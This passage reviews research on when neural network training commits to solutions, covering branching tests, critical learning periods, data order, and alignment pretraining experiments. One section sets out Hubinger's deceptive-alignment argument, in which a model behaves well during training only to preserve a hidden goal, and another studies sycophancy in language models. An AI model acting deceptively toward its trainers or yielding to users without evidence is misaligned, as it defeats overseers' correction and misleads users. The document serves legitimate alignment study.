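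*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive internal measures of learning from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This can make random change look like progress. If weights moved at random, their overlap with their final position would still rise steadily on average, because the final position includes every earlier step. A better measure is one the task defines in advance, such as attention to the relevant numbers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no knowledge of the task, although they reveal less about what the network is computing.

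The measure should also predict when new runs will learn. In the two-layer example with s = 1, a network at a = 0.0001 is 4.61 time units from the halfway point, and one at a = 0.01 is 2.30 time units away. In nucleation, by contrast, two networks waiting in the same trap have the same expected time left.

Passing these tests would rule out a wait for a rare fluctuation, but a steady drift would give many of the same results. To show that a network is leaving a saddle, researchers would also need to find slopes close to zero and a direction in which the loss curves downward, then check that the network accelerates along that direction.

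### Which cases researchers have tested

Sparse parity is the most thoroughly studied case. Barak and colleagues measured the spread of learning times, separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order, and tracked progress inside the network. All three results favour gradual growth. The most useful further experiments would be varying the initial scale and switching to large batches during the plateau.

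The evidence for modular arithmetic comes from different networks. Kataria's networks learned without mini-batch noise and at regular times, Nanda and colleagues measured internal progress, and *Omnigrok* varied the initial scale. These results count against nucleation as a general explanation of grokking, but the effect of initial scale also counts against slow escape from a saddle near zero.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* provides the clearest published case for a barrier, a trapped linear network, but it still lacks the batch-size and spread tests.

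Gopalani and Hu tracked attention and changed it directly, which explains what delayed learning in their transformer. They did not compare waiting times across noise levels or initial scales. For induction heads, arrival times varied little across Howe's 30 runs, and Dong found that larger batches shortened the wait in Pythia models. Both results are evidence against nucleation, but neither study took copies of one network at the plateau and continued training them with different batch sizes.

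Dong's hardest small task is the best remaining candidate for a delay that depends on chance, because learning times vary widely between runs and moderate noise speeds up learning. Copying a network during the delay, then training some copies with noise and others without, would show whether the noise carries the network over a barrier or only helps it cross a nearly flat region.

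## Finding when a run commits to one solution

Two runs can learn the same task at the same step and still finish with different weights, so knowing when a run learns a task is not enough to determine when it commits to one solution. According to the lock-in analogy, chance events early in training determine the solution, and later training cannot change it. Researchers test this by disturbing runs at different times and measuring how much of the disturbance remains at the end of training.

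### Why an early lead can last

Gradient descent strengthens whatever reduces the loss, and its updates get smaller as the error shrinks. Once one feature has reduced the error, rival features that could have done the same get smaller gradients. A feature with a slight lead may therefore end up responsible for most of the reduction in loss.

The simplest example is a network with two separate paths from input to output, each a chain of L single weights. The paths multiply the input by a₁ and a₂, the correct total is s, and the loss is ½(s − a₁ − a₂)². If the weights within each path are equal, path 1 changes at the rate

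da₁/dt = L a₁^(2 − 2/L) (s − a₁ − a₂),

and path 2 follows the same equation with a₂ in place of a₁ outside the bracket. With one path and two layers, this is the equation for slow escape from a saddle in the previous section. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, use equations of this kind to study competition between two pathways.

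With two layers, the exponent is 1, so both paths grow by the same percentage and a 10% lead stays at 10%. With three layers, the exponent is 4/3, so the larger path also grows faster in percentage terms. The difference a₂^(−1/3) − a₁^(−1/3) stays constant during training, which is enough to calculate where the paths end up. For s = 1, the final values are:

| Layers per path | Starting at 0.011 and 0.010 | Starting at 0.0011 and 0.0010 |
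|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Three | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Four | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.85 and 0.15 |

Smaller starting values give the lead more time to grow before the error reaches zero. When a₁ + a₂ = s, both slopes are zero and the shares stop changing.

The lead persists even though no barrier separates the possible splits. Every split that adds up to s has zero loss, so the network could move between them without raising the loss, but the loss gradient is zero at all of them, so nothing drives it to move. Weight decay does not restore equality either. Its penalty is proportional to a₁^(2/L) + a₂^(2/L), which is the same for every split when the network has two layers and is lowest when one path contributes all of s if it has three or more.

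The model also predicts when freezing a path affects the outcome. Suppose both paths have two layers and start at 0.01. A researcher freezes path 2 until path 1 has grown to 0.1, which takes about 1.2 units of time. Path 1 keeps its tenfold lead once path 2 is unfrozen, and the paths finish at 0.91 and 0.09. Freezing path 2 for the same time after the network has learned the task changes nothing, because there is no error left to change either path.

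### How to run a branching test

To find out when a real run commits, researchers copy it partway through and see whether the copies stay together. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the test in its current form, under the name instability analysis. The procedure is:

1. Train a network to step t and save its complete state, including the optimiser's.
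2. Make two copies. Either change the weights of one copy slightly and give both the same data in the same order, or leave the weights alone and give each copy a different order.
3. Train both copies to the end.
4. Measure how different they are.
5. Repeat for many values of t, and find the step after which the copies finish alike.

Four measurements are in common use:

- **Weight distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of weights.
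- **The interpolation barrier** is the extra loss on the straight line between the two networks. If their weights are θ and θ′ and the loss is ℓ, it is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′). Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected.
- **The barrier after matching** allows for the exchange symmetry of hidden units. An algorithm reorders the units of one network to resemble the other's as closely as possible, and the researcher then measures the barrier again.
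- **Agreement of outputs** is the share of test inputs on which the networks give the same answer. Some researchers compare internal signals as well.

These measurements can disagree, as the two-path network shows. Suppose each path has three layers and s = 1. In one network, every weight is 1 in path 1 and 0 in path 2. In the other, these values are reversed. Both networks compute the same function with zero loss. Halfway between them, every weight is 0.5, so each path multiplies the input by 0.125, the total is 0.25 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.28. The interpolation barrier is therefore 0.28, but a curved route that keeps a₁ + a₂ equal to 1 has no barrier. Swapping the paths in one network also makes the two networks identical.

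An interpolation barrier is a rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights. It isn't the same as an escape barrier, because a curved route may avoid the rise, and it doesn't show that the two networks compute different functions. Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss routes to exist between all the networks they compared, because earlier researchers had found them between image classifiers trained from different starting weights.

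Matching the units removes only part of this ambiguity. The matching algorithms may miss the best reordering, and networks have other symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU units. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) describes GPT-2 models trained from different seeds as computing nearly the same function in internal coordinates that are essentially rotated from one model to another. Reordering units cannot undo a rotation. It is also possible to mistake two different solutions for one, since two networks without a barrier between them can still give different answers to individual questions.

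### When image classifiers commit

Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies different data orders and different random distortions of the training images. They counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the line between the copies. A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. For all the larger classifiers, the barrier between copies that separated at step 0 was so high that networks near the middle of the line did no better than guessing.

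These classifiers became stable early in training. ResNet-20, a small network for 32 × 32 colour images, became stable after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3% of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5%. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which classify larger photographs, took 20% and 16%. When stability was measured on the training images, however, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested.

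Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same trend. Frankle and colleagues checked this for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run after the split and restarting the learning rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the trend was due to the state of the network at the split.

Training two copies of a network on different data orders disturbs the run at every step after the split. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead made a single disturbance, then trained both copies on identical data. They either added random noise to the weights or took an extra gradient step on a separate mini-batch, and scaled the change relative to the network's initial weights.

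In ResNet-20, an extra step with a size of 0.01% of the initial weights produced a large barrier when applied at the start of training. Changing one weight was enough. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% produced any barrier. Commitment therefore depends on the size of the disturbance as well as its timing, and a larger disturbance may still divert a run that ordinary mini-batch noise no longer can.

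Matching the units did not lower these barriers, although the same kind of algorithm does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions. Failing to find a good match is weak evidence for this, but they also averaged the outputs of the two copies. This improved accuracy more when the copies' internal signals differed more, whereas averaging two identical functions would not improve accuracy at all.

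Longer warm-up and larger batches made runs less sensitive to disturbances, while Adam made them more sensitive. The most stable variant was a wide network with few layers. This agrees with the two-path model, in which extra depth amplifies small leads. Even with a tenfold longer warm-up, this network had barriers after a disturbance at the start of training.

Kwok and colleagues found that, near the start, training is extremely sensitive to small differences, but they did not identify the mechanism. They looked for exponential growth in both the weight distance and the barrier and found none, although the name "butterfly effect" suggests chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially.

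Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, did a similar experiment with a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, a substantial barrier appeared only if they disturbed the weights before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. In ResNet-20, the cutoff was between steps 100 and 500. The copies from early disturbances also disagreed on many test images, which is more direct evidence than the barrier that they had learned different functions.

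They also followed the network's kernel, the quantity that researchers used to detect silent alignment. Its direction changed rapidly in the early period. It then kept changing but stayed within a narrow cone around its earlier direction, so the network was still learning, but within a more limited range.

VGG-16 committed before ResNet-20 in the experiments by Frankle and colleagues, but after it in those by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies used different training settings and different disturbances. Frankle and colleagues applied one that lasted for the rest of training, while Zhou and colleagues applied a single tiny push. A given network probably has no single step at which it commits, so any reported step should be given with the disturbance used to find it.

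When a run appears to commit also depends on which barrier is measured. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) branched runs of a deeper network, ResNet-110, and measured the curvature of the loss along the lines between copies. For later splits, the loss along the line was low, but its curvature still rose between the two ends. Noise tends to push a network away from sharply curved regions, so this rise can act as an entropic barrier. The entropic barrier persisted for later splits than the loss barrier did, which suggests that a run's choices keep narrowing after it has committed by the usual test.

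### Branching language models

Kwok and colleagues found that copies of a pretrained image classifier largely stay together during fine-tuning, as we might expect, since their starting weights already have structure. Fully pretrained ResNet-50 networks were much more stable than networks with random weights, but checkpoints from 0.24% of the way through pretraining behaved more like new networks. Networks were also more stable when moving from a task with 100 kinds of object to one with 10 than when moving in the other direction.

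Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text answers or implies another, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems, longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases. These results count against a simple version of lock-in in which structure hardens steadily during training. The distance between the copies' weights also had little or no relation to the barrier between them in these models, although the two rose together in image classifiers.

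Speck and Shepard ran a branching test during pretraining, using the smallest disturbance that a data set allows. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, using eight seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch, while a comparison run with the same seed kept the original. The two runs had identical weights until then and saw the same data afterwards.

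Fifty steps later, the models still predicted the inserted passage slightly better than models that had seen a different one, but by the end of training there was no detectable difference. The weights still differed, and the distance between a changed run and its twin reached 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The interpolation barrier was only 3% of the barrier between runs with different seeds, so one text had moved the network far without taking it to a separate region. Since step 200 is only 2% of the run, this result fits the early commitment of the image classifiers. However, Speck and Shepard did not make the change at any earlier step, so they could not show that the run had ever been less stable.

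A gradual measure gives a different impression of timing. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that predict text one byte at a time and branched them at four points. They measured how much averaging the copies' predictions lowered the loss, which is zero if the copies always agree, and compared this with the gain from averaging fully independent runs. If the copies share the first b bytes of a run of T bytes, the fraction of the gain they lose is approximately

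0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

By this formula, copies that share the first 0.5% of training lose 8% of their diversity, those that share the first 12.5% lose 34%, and those that share the first half lose 63%. The formula cannot hold at the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% for copies that share the whole run, which are identical and so have lost 100%. It also doesn't correct for late branches having had less time to separate.

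Even so, there is no sign of a sudden commitment. Frankle and colleagues found that barriers disappeared after 1.5% to 20% of training, and at 20% the formula still leaves 58% of the diversity in outputs. The two results come from different kinds of network, but they suggest that a run can settle into one region of weights well before its predictions settle.

### Critical learning periods

In a branching test, both copies usually train on the same data, so the test measures path dependence. Testing for lock-in means checking whether later training can displace early structure, which requires changing the training data. The classic experiments are modeled on critical periods in animals. If a kitten cannot see through one eye during a certain period after birth, that eye's vision is permanently impaired, while the same deprivation does little harm to an adult cat.

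In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, made by shrinking 32 × 32 images to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then switched to sharp images for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network was much worse than one trained only on sharp images, with up to three times the error. They also blurred the images for 40 epochs at different stages of training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and a late blur did little or no damage.

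The type of damage mattered more than its severity. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing every image with random noise did less harm than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. This suggests that the harm comes from what the network learns during the blurred period, not just from lost training time. The harm from blurring was also greater in networks with more layers.

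Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found the same damage, then removed almost all of it by resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1. In this set-up the rate falls by 3% per epoch, so it is 0.016 after 60 epochs of blur and 0.0014 after 140. A network that first sees sharp images that late can take only small steps. In a related experiment, where the early training used only 1,000 sharp images, the damage disappeared entirely.

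The falling learning rate cannot fully explain the critical period, because Achille and colleagues also found one at a constant rate. But Pawlak found that networks recovered better when the new rate was higher, so most of the damage reported as permanent in the original experiments was damage that small steps could not repair. In physical terms, the low learning rate late in training froze the structure, and raising the rate reheated the network enough to change it. Only the small gap that remained could be lock-in in the strict sense.

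### Critical periods in deep linear networks

Kleinman and colleagues showed that critical periods can occur without a falling learning rate or nonlinear units. They trained a linear network with two four-layer pathways and stopped one pathway from learning for 150 epochs. When this pause came at the start of training, the other pathway learned every pattern in the data. A pause in the middle affected only the patterns that the network had not yet learned, and a pause near the end had no effect. Each pattern separately behaved as the two-path model describes. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise attributes these critical periods to winner-take-all dynamics, in which half of the network compensates for a defect in the other half.

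The complete network still learned the same function in all three cases, though the early interference permanently changed where the network stored each pattern.

Kleinman and colleagues tested for lasting effects on networks' answers with another task, filling in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table. They trained linear networks first on a table built from ten independent patterns, then on one built from five. When the networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, long training on the first table left three-layer networks with larger errors on the missing entries of the second. When they were given 3,000 or 4,000, the first table had no lasting effect. One-layer networks showed no effect in any of these tests, but they could not learn to fill in missing entries at all.

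The amount of later data decides the outcome because 2,000 entries fit many completed tables, and early training influences which one the network reaches. With 4,000 entries, the data rule out the alternatives. Lock-in should therefore appear where the later data leave several good solutions open, and an experimenter can check whether more of that data removes it.

The effect may also be preventable. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) found that networks combining two sources of input were much more resilient if they also had to reconstruct one source from the other.

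### The order of data in language-model pretraining

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) looked for the same kind of damage in models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. One group of models trained on English throughout. The others spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all the models trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that started with other data finished with a higher loss on English.

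This is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it appears, because the English-first models also trained on English for about twice as long. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, but language models often keep improving slowly with more data. They also did not restart the learning-rate schedule at the switch, and Pawlak's results suggest that this can make early effects look permanent. A fairer test would be to train every model on the same texts in different orders, then raise the learning rate to see whether the gap closes.

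In their better-designed experiments, small image classifiers first learned random labels, then trained for much longer on the correct task until their performance stopped improving. Narrow networks still performed worse than networks that had started with the correct task, but for wide networks the difference nearly vanished. The units that responded most strongly in the two training periods also overlapped less as width increased, at least up to a point. Wide networks may therefore learn the correct task by using different units rather than by undoing the structure they formed earlier.

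Mixing in some of the later data from the start reduced the harm. In the language models, Harwani and Zheng replaced 30% of the training batches with English text from a sample of the later data, which lowered the final loss on English in every case they tested with 1 billion weights. These models also trained on more English overall, so it's unclear whether the timing or the amount of English was responsible.

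Early structure can also survive without showing in a model's performance. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them abruptly and completely to another. Traces of the first language remained in the models long afterwards, even where no measurable skill in it did. The paper suggests that early structure becomes fixed as later learning comes to depend on it. This is similar to how a crystal's first layers constrain the rest. Dong's Pythia model failed to learn copying after long training on plain text, which is a more direct case of early structure blocking a new ability.

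### Early selection of features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to describe another network's internal signals. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each signal from a small number of them. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as verbs or place names. *Feature Lottery?* examines how early in training researchers can tell which features will turn out well.

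The experiment trained a dictionary for 20,000 steps on signals from a fully trained Pythia model with 160 million weights. The dictionary had 2,048 features, 64 of them active for each token. The paper scored each feature for purity, or how far it responded to a single part of speech. It then calculated the rank correlation between purity at each step and purity at the end. A correlation of 1 means that the features are already in their final order by purity.

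| Step | Share of training | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

The result at 5% held with three seeds and another type of sparse autoencoder. Correlations were between 0.26 and 0.41 for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features. The correlations persisted among features that respond to words of similar frequency, so common words such as "the" do not explain them.

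The features that ranked in the top tenth at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82, about 1.5 times the median of about 0.56 for the whole dictionary. The bottom tenth reached 0.47. The paper describes 0.82 as 12 times the level expected from random selection, but its baseline is 1/15, from the 15 parts of speech, rather than the typical purity of finished features picked at random.

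A correlation of 0.41 at 5% of training means that most of the final order was still undecided, and the steady rise afterwards looks more like gradual commitment than a single random choice. The score also measures only how selective a feature is, so a feature that switched from nouns to verbs could keep a high purity throughout. Because the language model's weights never changed, the experiment shows how features form in a dictionary, which may differ from how they form in a language model.

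A branching test would show whether the early state of a run determines its final features or is only correlated with them. Researchers could copy one dictionary at step 1,000, train the copies on different data orders, and count how many features end up responding to the same tokens in every copy. Repeating this from steps 50 and 10,000 would show how quickly that number rises as the branching point moves later.

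## Testing whether early training shapes the finished model's behaviour

Alignment researchers want to know whether early training decides how the finished model behaves, especially in situations its training data did not cover. Knowing when a run settles on its weights or features is not enough to answer this, because two networks can use different features and still behave alike in every way that matters to a user.

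### The debate over path dependence

The alignment researchers Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, described two extremes of path dependence. When it is high, the finished model depends strongly on which circuits form early, these circuits vary from run to run, and the model's general character changes little late in training. When it is low, every run ends with much the same model, regardless of what it learned first. They did not commit to either view.

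They suggested how early training could shape the finished model and how its effects could be lost. An early feature can remove the gradient that a rival feature would have needed, as in the two-path network. But a late change similar to grokking could wipe out the early circuits. Training could then look path-dependent until near the end, when the differences between runs would disappear.

If path dependence is high, developers can examine a model halfway through training, while it is still fairly weak, and expect the results to hold later. Early corrections should also last. However, two companies with slightly different recipes could produce models that behave very differently, so safety evidence about one would not carry over to the other. If path dependence is low, early checks and corrections are less useful, but results from one company are more likely to apply to another.

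Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment also depends on whether path dependence is high or low. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. For high path dependence, he describes a sequence of stages. The model first acquires a proxy, a goal that happens to correlate with good performance. It then learns more about the world, including that it is in training. As its goal becomes more long-term, performing well becomes a way to get through training with the goal intact. The goal then stops affecting performance, so gradient descent no longer corrects it, and it "crystallises". If path dependence is low, this sequence is little guide to the finished model, because a run that went through these stages could still end with an honest model. The outcome then depends on how many settings of the weights produce each kind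 of model, which favours simpler kinds.

Hebbar and Hubinger split path dependence into claims that researchers could test separately. They could, for example, train models with several seeds and compare how they generalise, or pause a run halfway and try to predict the finished model. Researchers could also move the weights part of the way towards another run's solution. If the run is already locked into its own solution, further training should undo a small move but not a large one. Hebbar and Hubinger guessed that the results of these tests would tend to agree, but had no proof.

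Some readers expected very little path dependence in current architectures. One pointed out that induction heads form at about the same point in models of many sizes. That reader also noted that low path dependence is hard to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs, while a single clear difference is enough to show high path dependence.

Another reader replied that the most important source of path dependence may be a model's influence on its own training data. This happens by default in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, but not when it learns to predict a fixed collection of text. Suppose a model has two equally good ways of answering. It starts with one training example of each, chooses between them in proportion to the examples it has, and adds each answer to its training data. The final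 share of either kind is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and early choices affect it most. The first choice raises the expected final share of the chosen kind from 50% to 67%, while a choice made when there are 50 examples of each shifts it by only half a percentage point. Experiments that reorder a fixed data set leave out this feedback, so they may underestimate path dependence in reinforcement learning.

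### How order leaves a trace

Even with fixed data, the order of two training steps usually matters. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains this by the curvature of the loss: the review notes that the first step moves the weights to a place where the second step's slope is different. If batches A and B have slopes g_A and g_B and curvatures H_A and H_B, then taking A before B instead of B before A changes the final weights by approximately

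η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where η is the learning rate. For example, let batch A have the loss ½(w − 1)² and batch B the loss ½(w + 1)². Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, A then B leads to w = −0.01, and B then A leads to w = 0.01. In both cases, the more recent batch has the stronger influence.

Later training determines what happens to this difference of 0.02. If both networks continue on the loss ½w², the difference shrinks by 10% per step, and only 1% of it is left after 44 steps. If the later loss does not depend on w, the difference stays the same, even though no barrier separates the networks. Only the third case, a later loss of ¼(w² − 1)², resembles lock-in. The networks then roll into separate valleys at −1 and 1, and the difference grows to 2, with an escape barrier of 0.25 between the valleys.

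The order of training examples can have much larger effects. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on addition modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible questions and varying only their order. With two fixed orderings, the networks reached 99.5% test accuracy within 487 and 659 passes through the data. With random shuffling, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The frequencies in the network's solution matched the structure of the ordering. This is evidence that a network can learn from the sequence of batches, but because the ordering affected every pass, it doesn't show that early batches matter more than late ones.

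### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ordinary tests can miss differences between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The models had learned different rules that gave the same answers to most ordinary questions.

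Differences can also stay hidden until further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) copied an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights partway through its training, after about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens from a different source, then gave all the copies the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It consisted of fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

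After the fine-tuning, a copy trained earlier on safety-related text refused harmful requests about as often as one trained on web pages. The preference training, which did not target safety, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy, averaged over three tests and three seeds. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered it, by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

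Lu and colleagues then gave two copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Preference training lowered refusals by an average of 20.9 points over the three tests when the safety text came last, and by 35.9 points when it came first. The larger drop was similar to that in copies with no safety text. This is clear path dependence, but the reverse of early lock-in, since 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the safety text's protection.

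Mixing a skill's data into earlier training can still help the skill survive later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million weights on general text, then on music data, and finally on chemistry data. In one experiment, every model saw the music data exactly once, but the share seen during pretraining varied. Models that saw more of it during pretraining had a higher loss on music just before the chemistry training, but a lower loss afterwards. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises developers to use specialised data as early as possible, but Feng and colleagues found that it was best to use some of the data in pretraining and some in post-training.

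Researchers have also directly changed the structure that networks learn early in training. Partway through training, BERT suddenly develops attention heads that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, and then becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers used a penalty to suppress this attention pattern early in training and removed the penalty at different times. The networks learned the pattern as soon as the penalty ended, and grammatical ability followed, so early training was not a critical period for learning them.

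The suppression still affected the finished networks. On most types of grammar question, networks scored highest after brief suppression and lowest when suppression lasted until an alternative strategy appeared. An early structure can therefore influence later performance even if the network can still acquire it late. The intervention changed the loss function as well as the timing, so the result is less direct evidence about the effects of data order.

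### Moving alignment data within pretraining

Several groups have tested whether models behave better if developers introduce values or safety training early. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems that act well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training data and cut the share of misaligned choices, measured before post-training, from 45% to 9%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful web text to include explanations of the danger, added examples of refusals and, for some models, marked harmful passages with a special tag. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution of values, into about 10% of documents.

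| | Model and pretraining data | Timings compared | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | Throughout, or only in a short final stage | Misaligned choices in 13.2% and 15.2% of cases |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion weights, 600 billion tokens | Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never | Middle starts were safest with ordinary sampling; a 0% start was safest when the tags guided the choice of text |
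| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | Throughout, or only in the final stage | Risky choices in moral dilemmas were 19 points lower with reflections throughout; resistance to jailbreaks was no better |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. In the jailbreak results, as in those of Lu and colleagues, refusals seem to depend heavily on recent data. The results on moral dilemmas are better evidence that early training matters, because Minder and colleagues gave both models the same reflections and the same post-training. The advantage was only about 4 points in smaller models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, so it may grow with scale, although model size and data increased together.

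That advantage appeared only when the post-training answers were in the style of the reflections. Minder and colleagues describe training on such answers as binding the assistant to a persona learned in pretraining. In their interpretation, pretraining supplied a set of values and post-training determined whether the assistant used them.

But none of the comparisons in the table includes a model trained on the special data only at the beginning. A model trained on it throughout also gets it late, so the experiments can show that late exposure alone is not enough, but not that the effect of early exposure lasts without later exposure. The closest test is the reversed order in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where the early safety text had little lasting effect.

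Experiments that vary the timing of special data often vary its amount too. Tice and colleagues trained one model on about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens spread throughout training and another on 0.5 billion at the end. A reader of the LessWrong post on *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that content mattered more than order, and proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the same number of documents before post-training it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) has an even larger imbalance, with 5.12 million relevant tokens when they came before instruction tuning and about 0.19 million when they came during it.

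In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. The team argues that timing must matter too, because more data did not always make models safer. But the same result could occur if a moderate amount of data is best regardless of timing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give every model the same number of safety examples.

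### Results after reasoning training

More post-training may overwhelm these effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training.

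On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the models still differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored similarly, and both scored at least as well as models trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

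Stories about badly behaved AIs may also have improved behaviour in an experiment by Tice and colleagues. Their model trained with extra misalignment documents made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. OpenAI suggests that such documents may make misbehaviour more familiar to the model, which could make it easier to train away. If so, early data can have a lasting influence without the model copying the behaviour in it.

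OpenAI introduced its documents after pretraining, so this result does not rule out a stronger effect from introducing them earlier. But it shows that a difference on questions resembling the training documents is a poor predictor of behaviour in other situations.

### Predicting the finished model from an earlier checkpoint

The most extensive test of mid-training evaluation concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They gave each model a short moral account and a verdict it had supposedly already reached. They then tested whether the model was more likely to change the verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral reply.

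Most models already gave in to users before post-training. The probability that a model would change its verdict when a user disagreed typically rose or fell by only 11 percentage points between the pretrained and released versions. Testing the pretrained model could therefore give a rough idea of how sycophantic the released one would be on average.

The pretrained checkpoint's answers could not identify the questions on which the finished model would give way under pressure. Huang and Cai first predicted where the finished model would give way from each checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error they could remove by adding that checkpoint's answers under pressure. In the models that went through fine-tuning and preference training, adding the pretrained checkpoint's answers removed at most 15% of that error. For one model, Tülu-3 8B, adding answers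 from the checkpoint after preference training removed 85%, while adding answers from a model with the same base but different post-training removed 19%.

This behaviour therefore depended mainly on the model's path through post-training. The routes differed in data as well as method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. However, when reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model, predicting from the pretrained checkpoint removed between 33% and 94% of the error, so how well early checks predict later behaviour depends on what kind of training follows.

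### Evidence that runs converge

Researchers found that language models of different sizes tend to learn the same examples in a consistent order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on randomly ordered text and on three sequences sorted by measures of linguistic difficulty. All the models passed through the same series of statistically defined phases. The order of the text affected how long each phase lasted and how stable training was, but the differences in stability were smaller in larger models.

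A small experiment in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) used the same early training examples in three different orders. After 2.5 billion tokens, overall perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, ranged from 7.67 to 7.70, a difference of about 0.4%. The order with the best overall perplexity did slightly worse than the others on web text.

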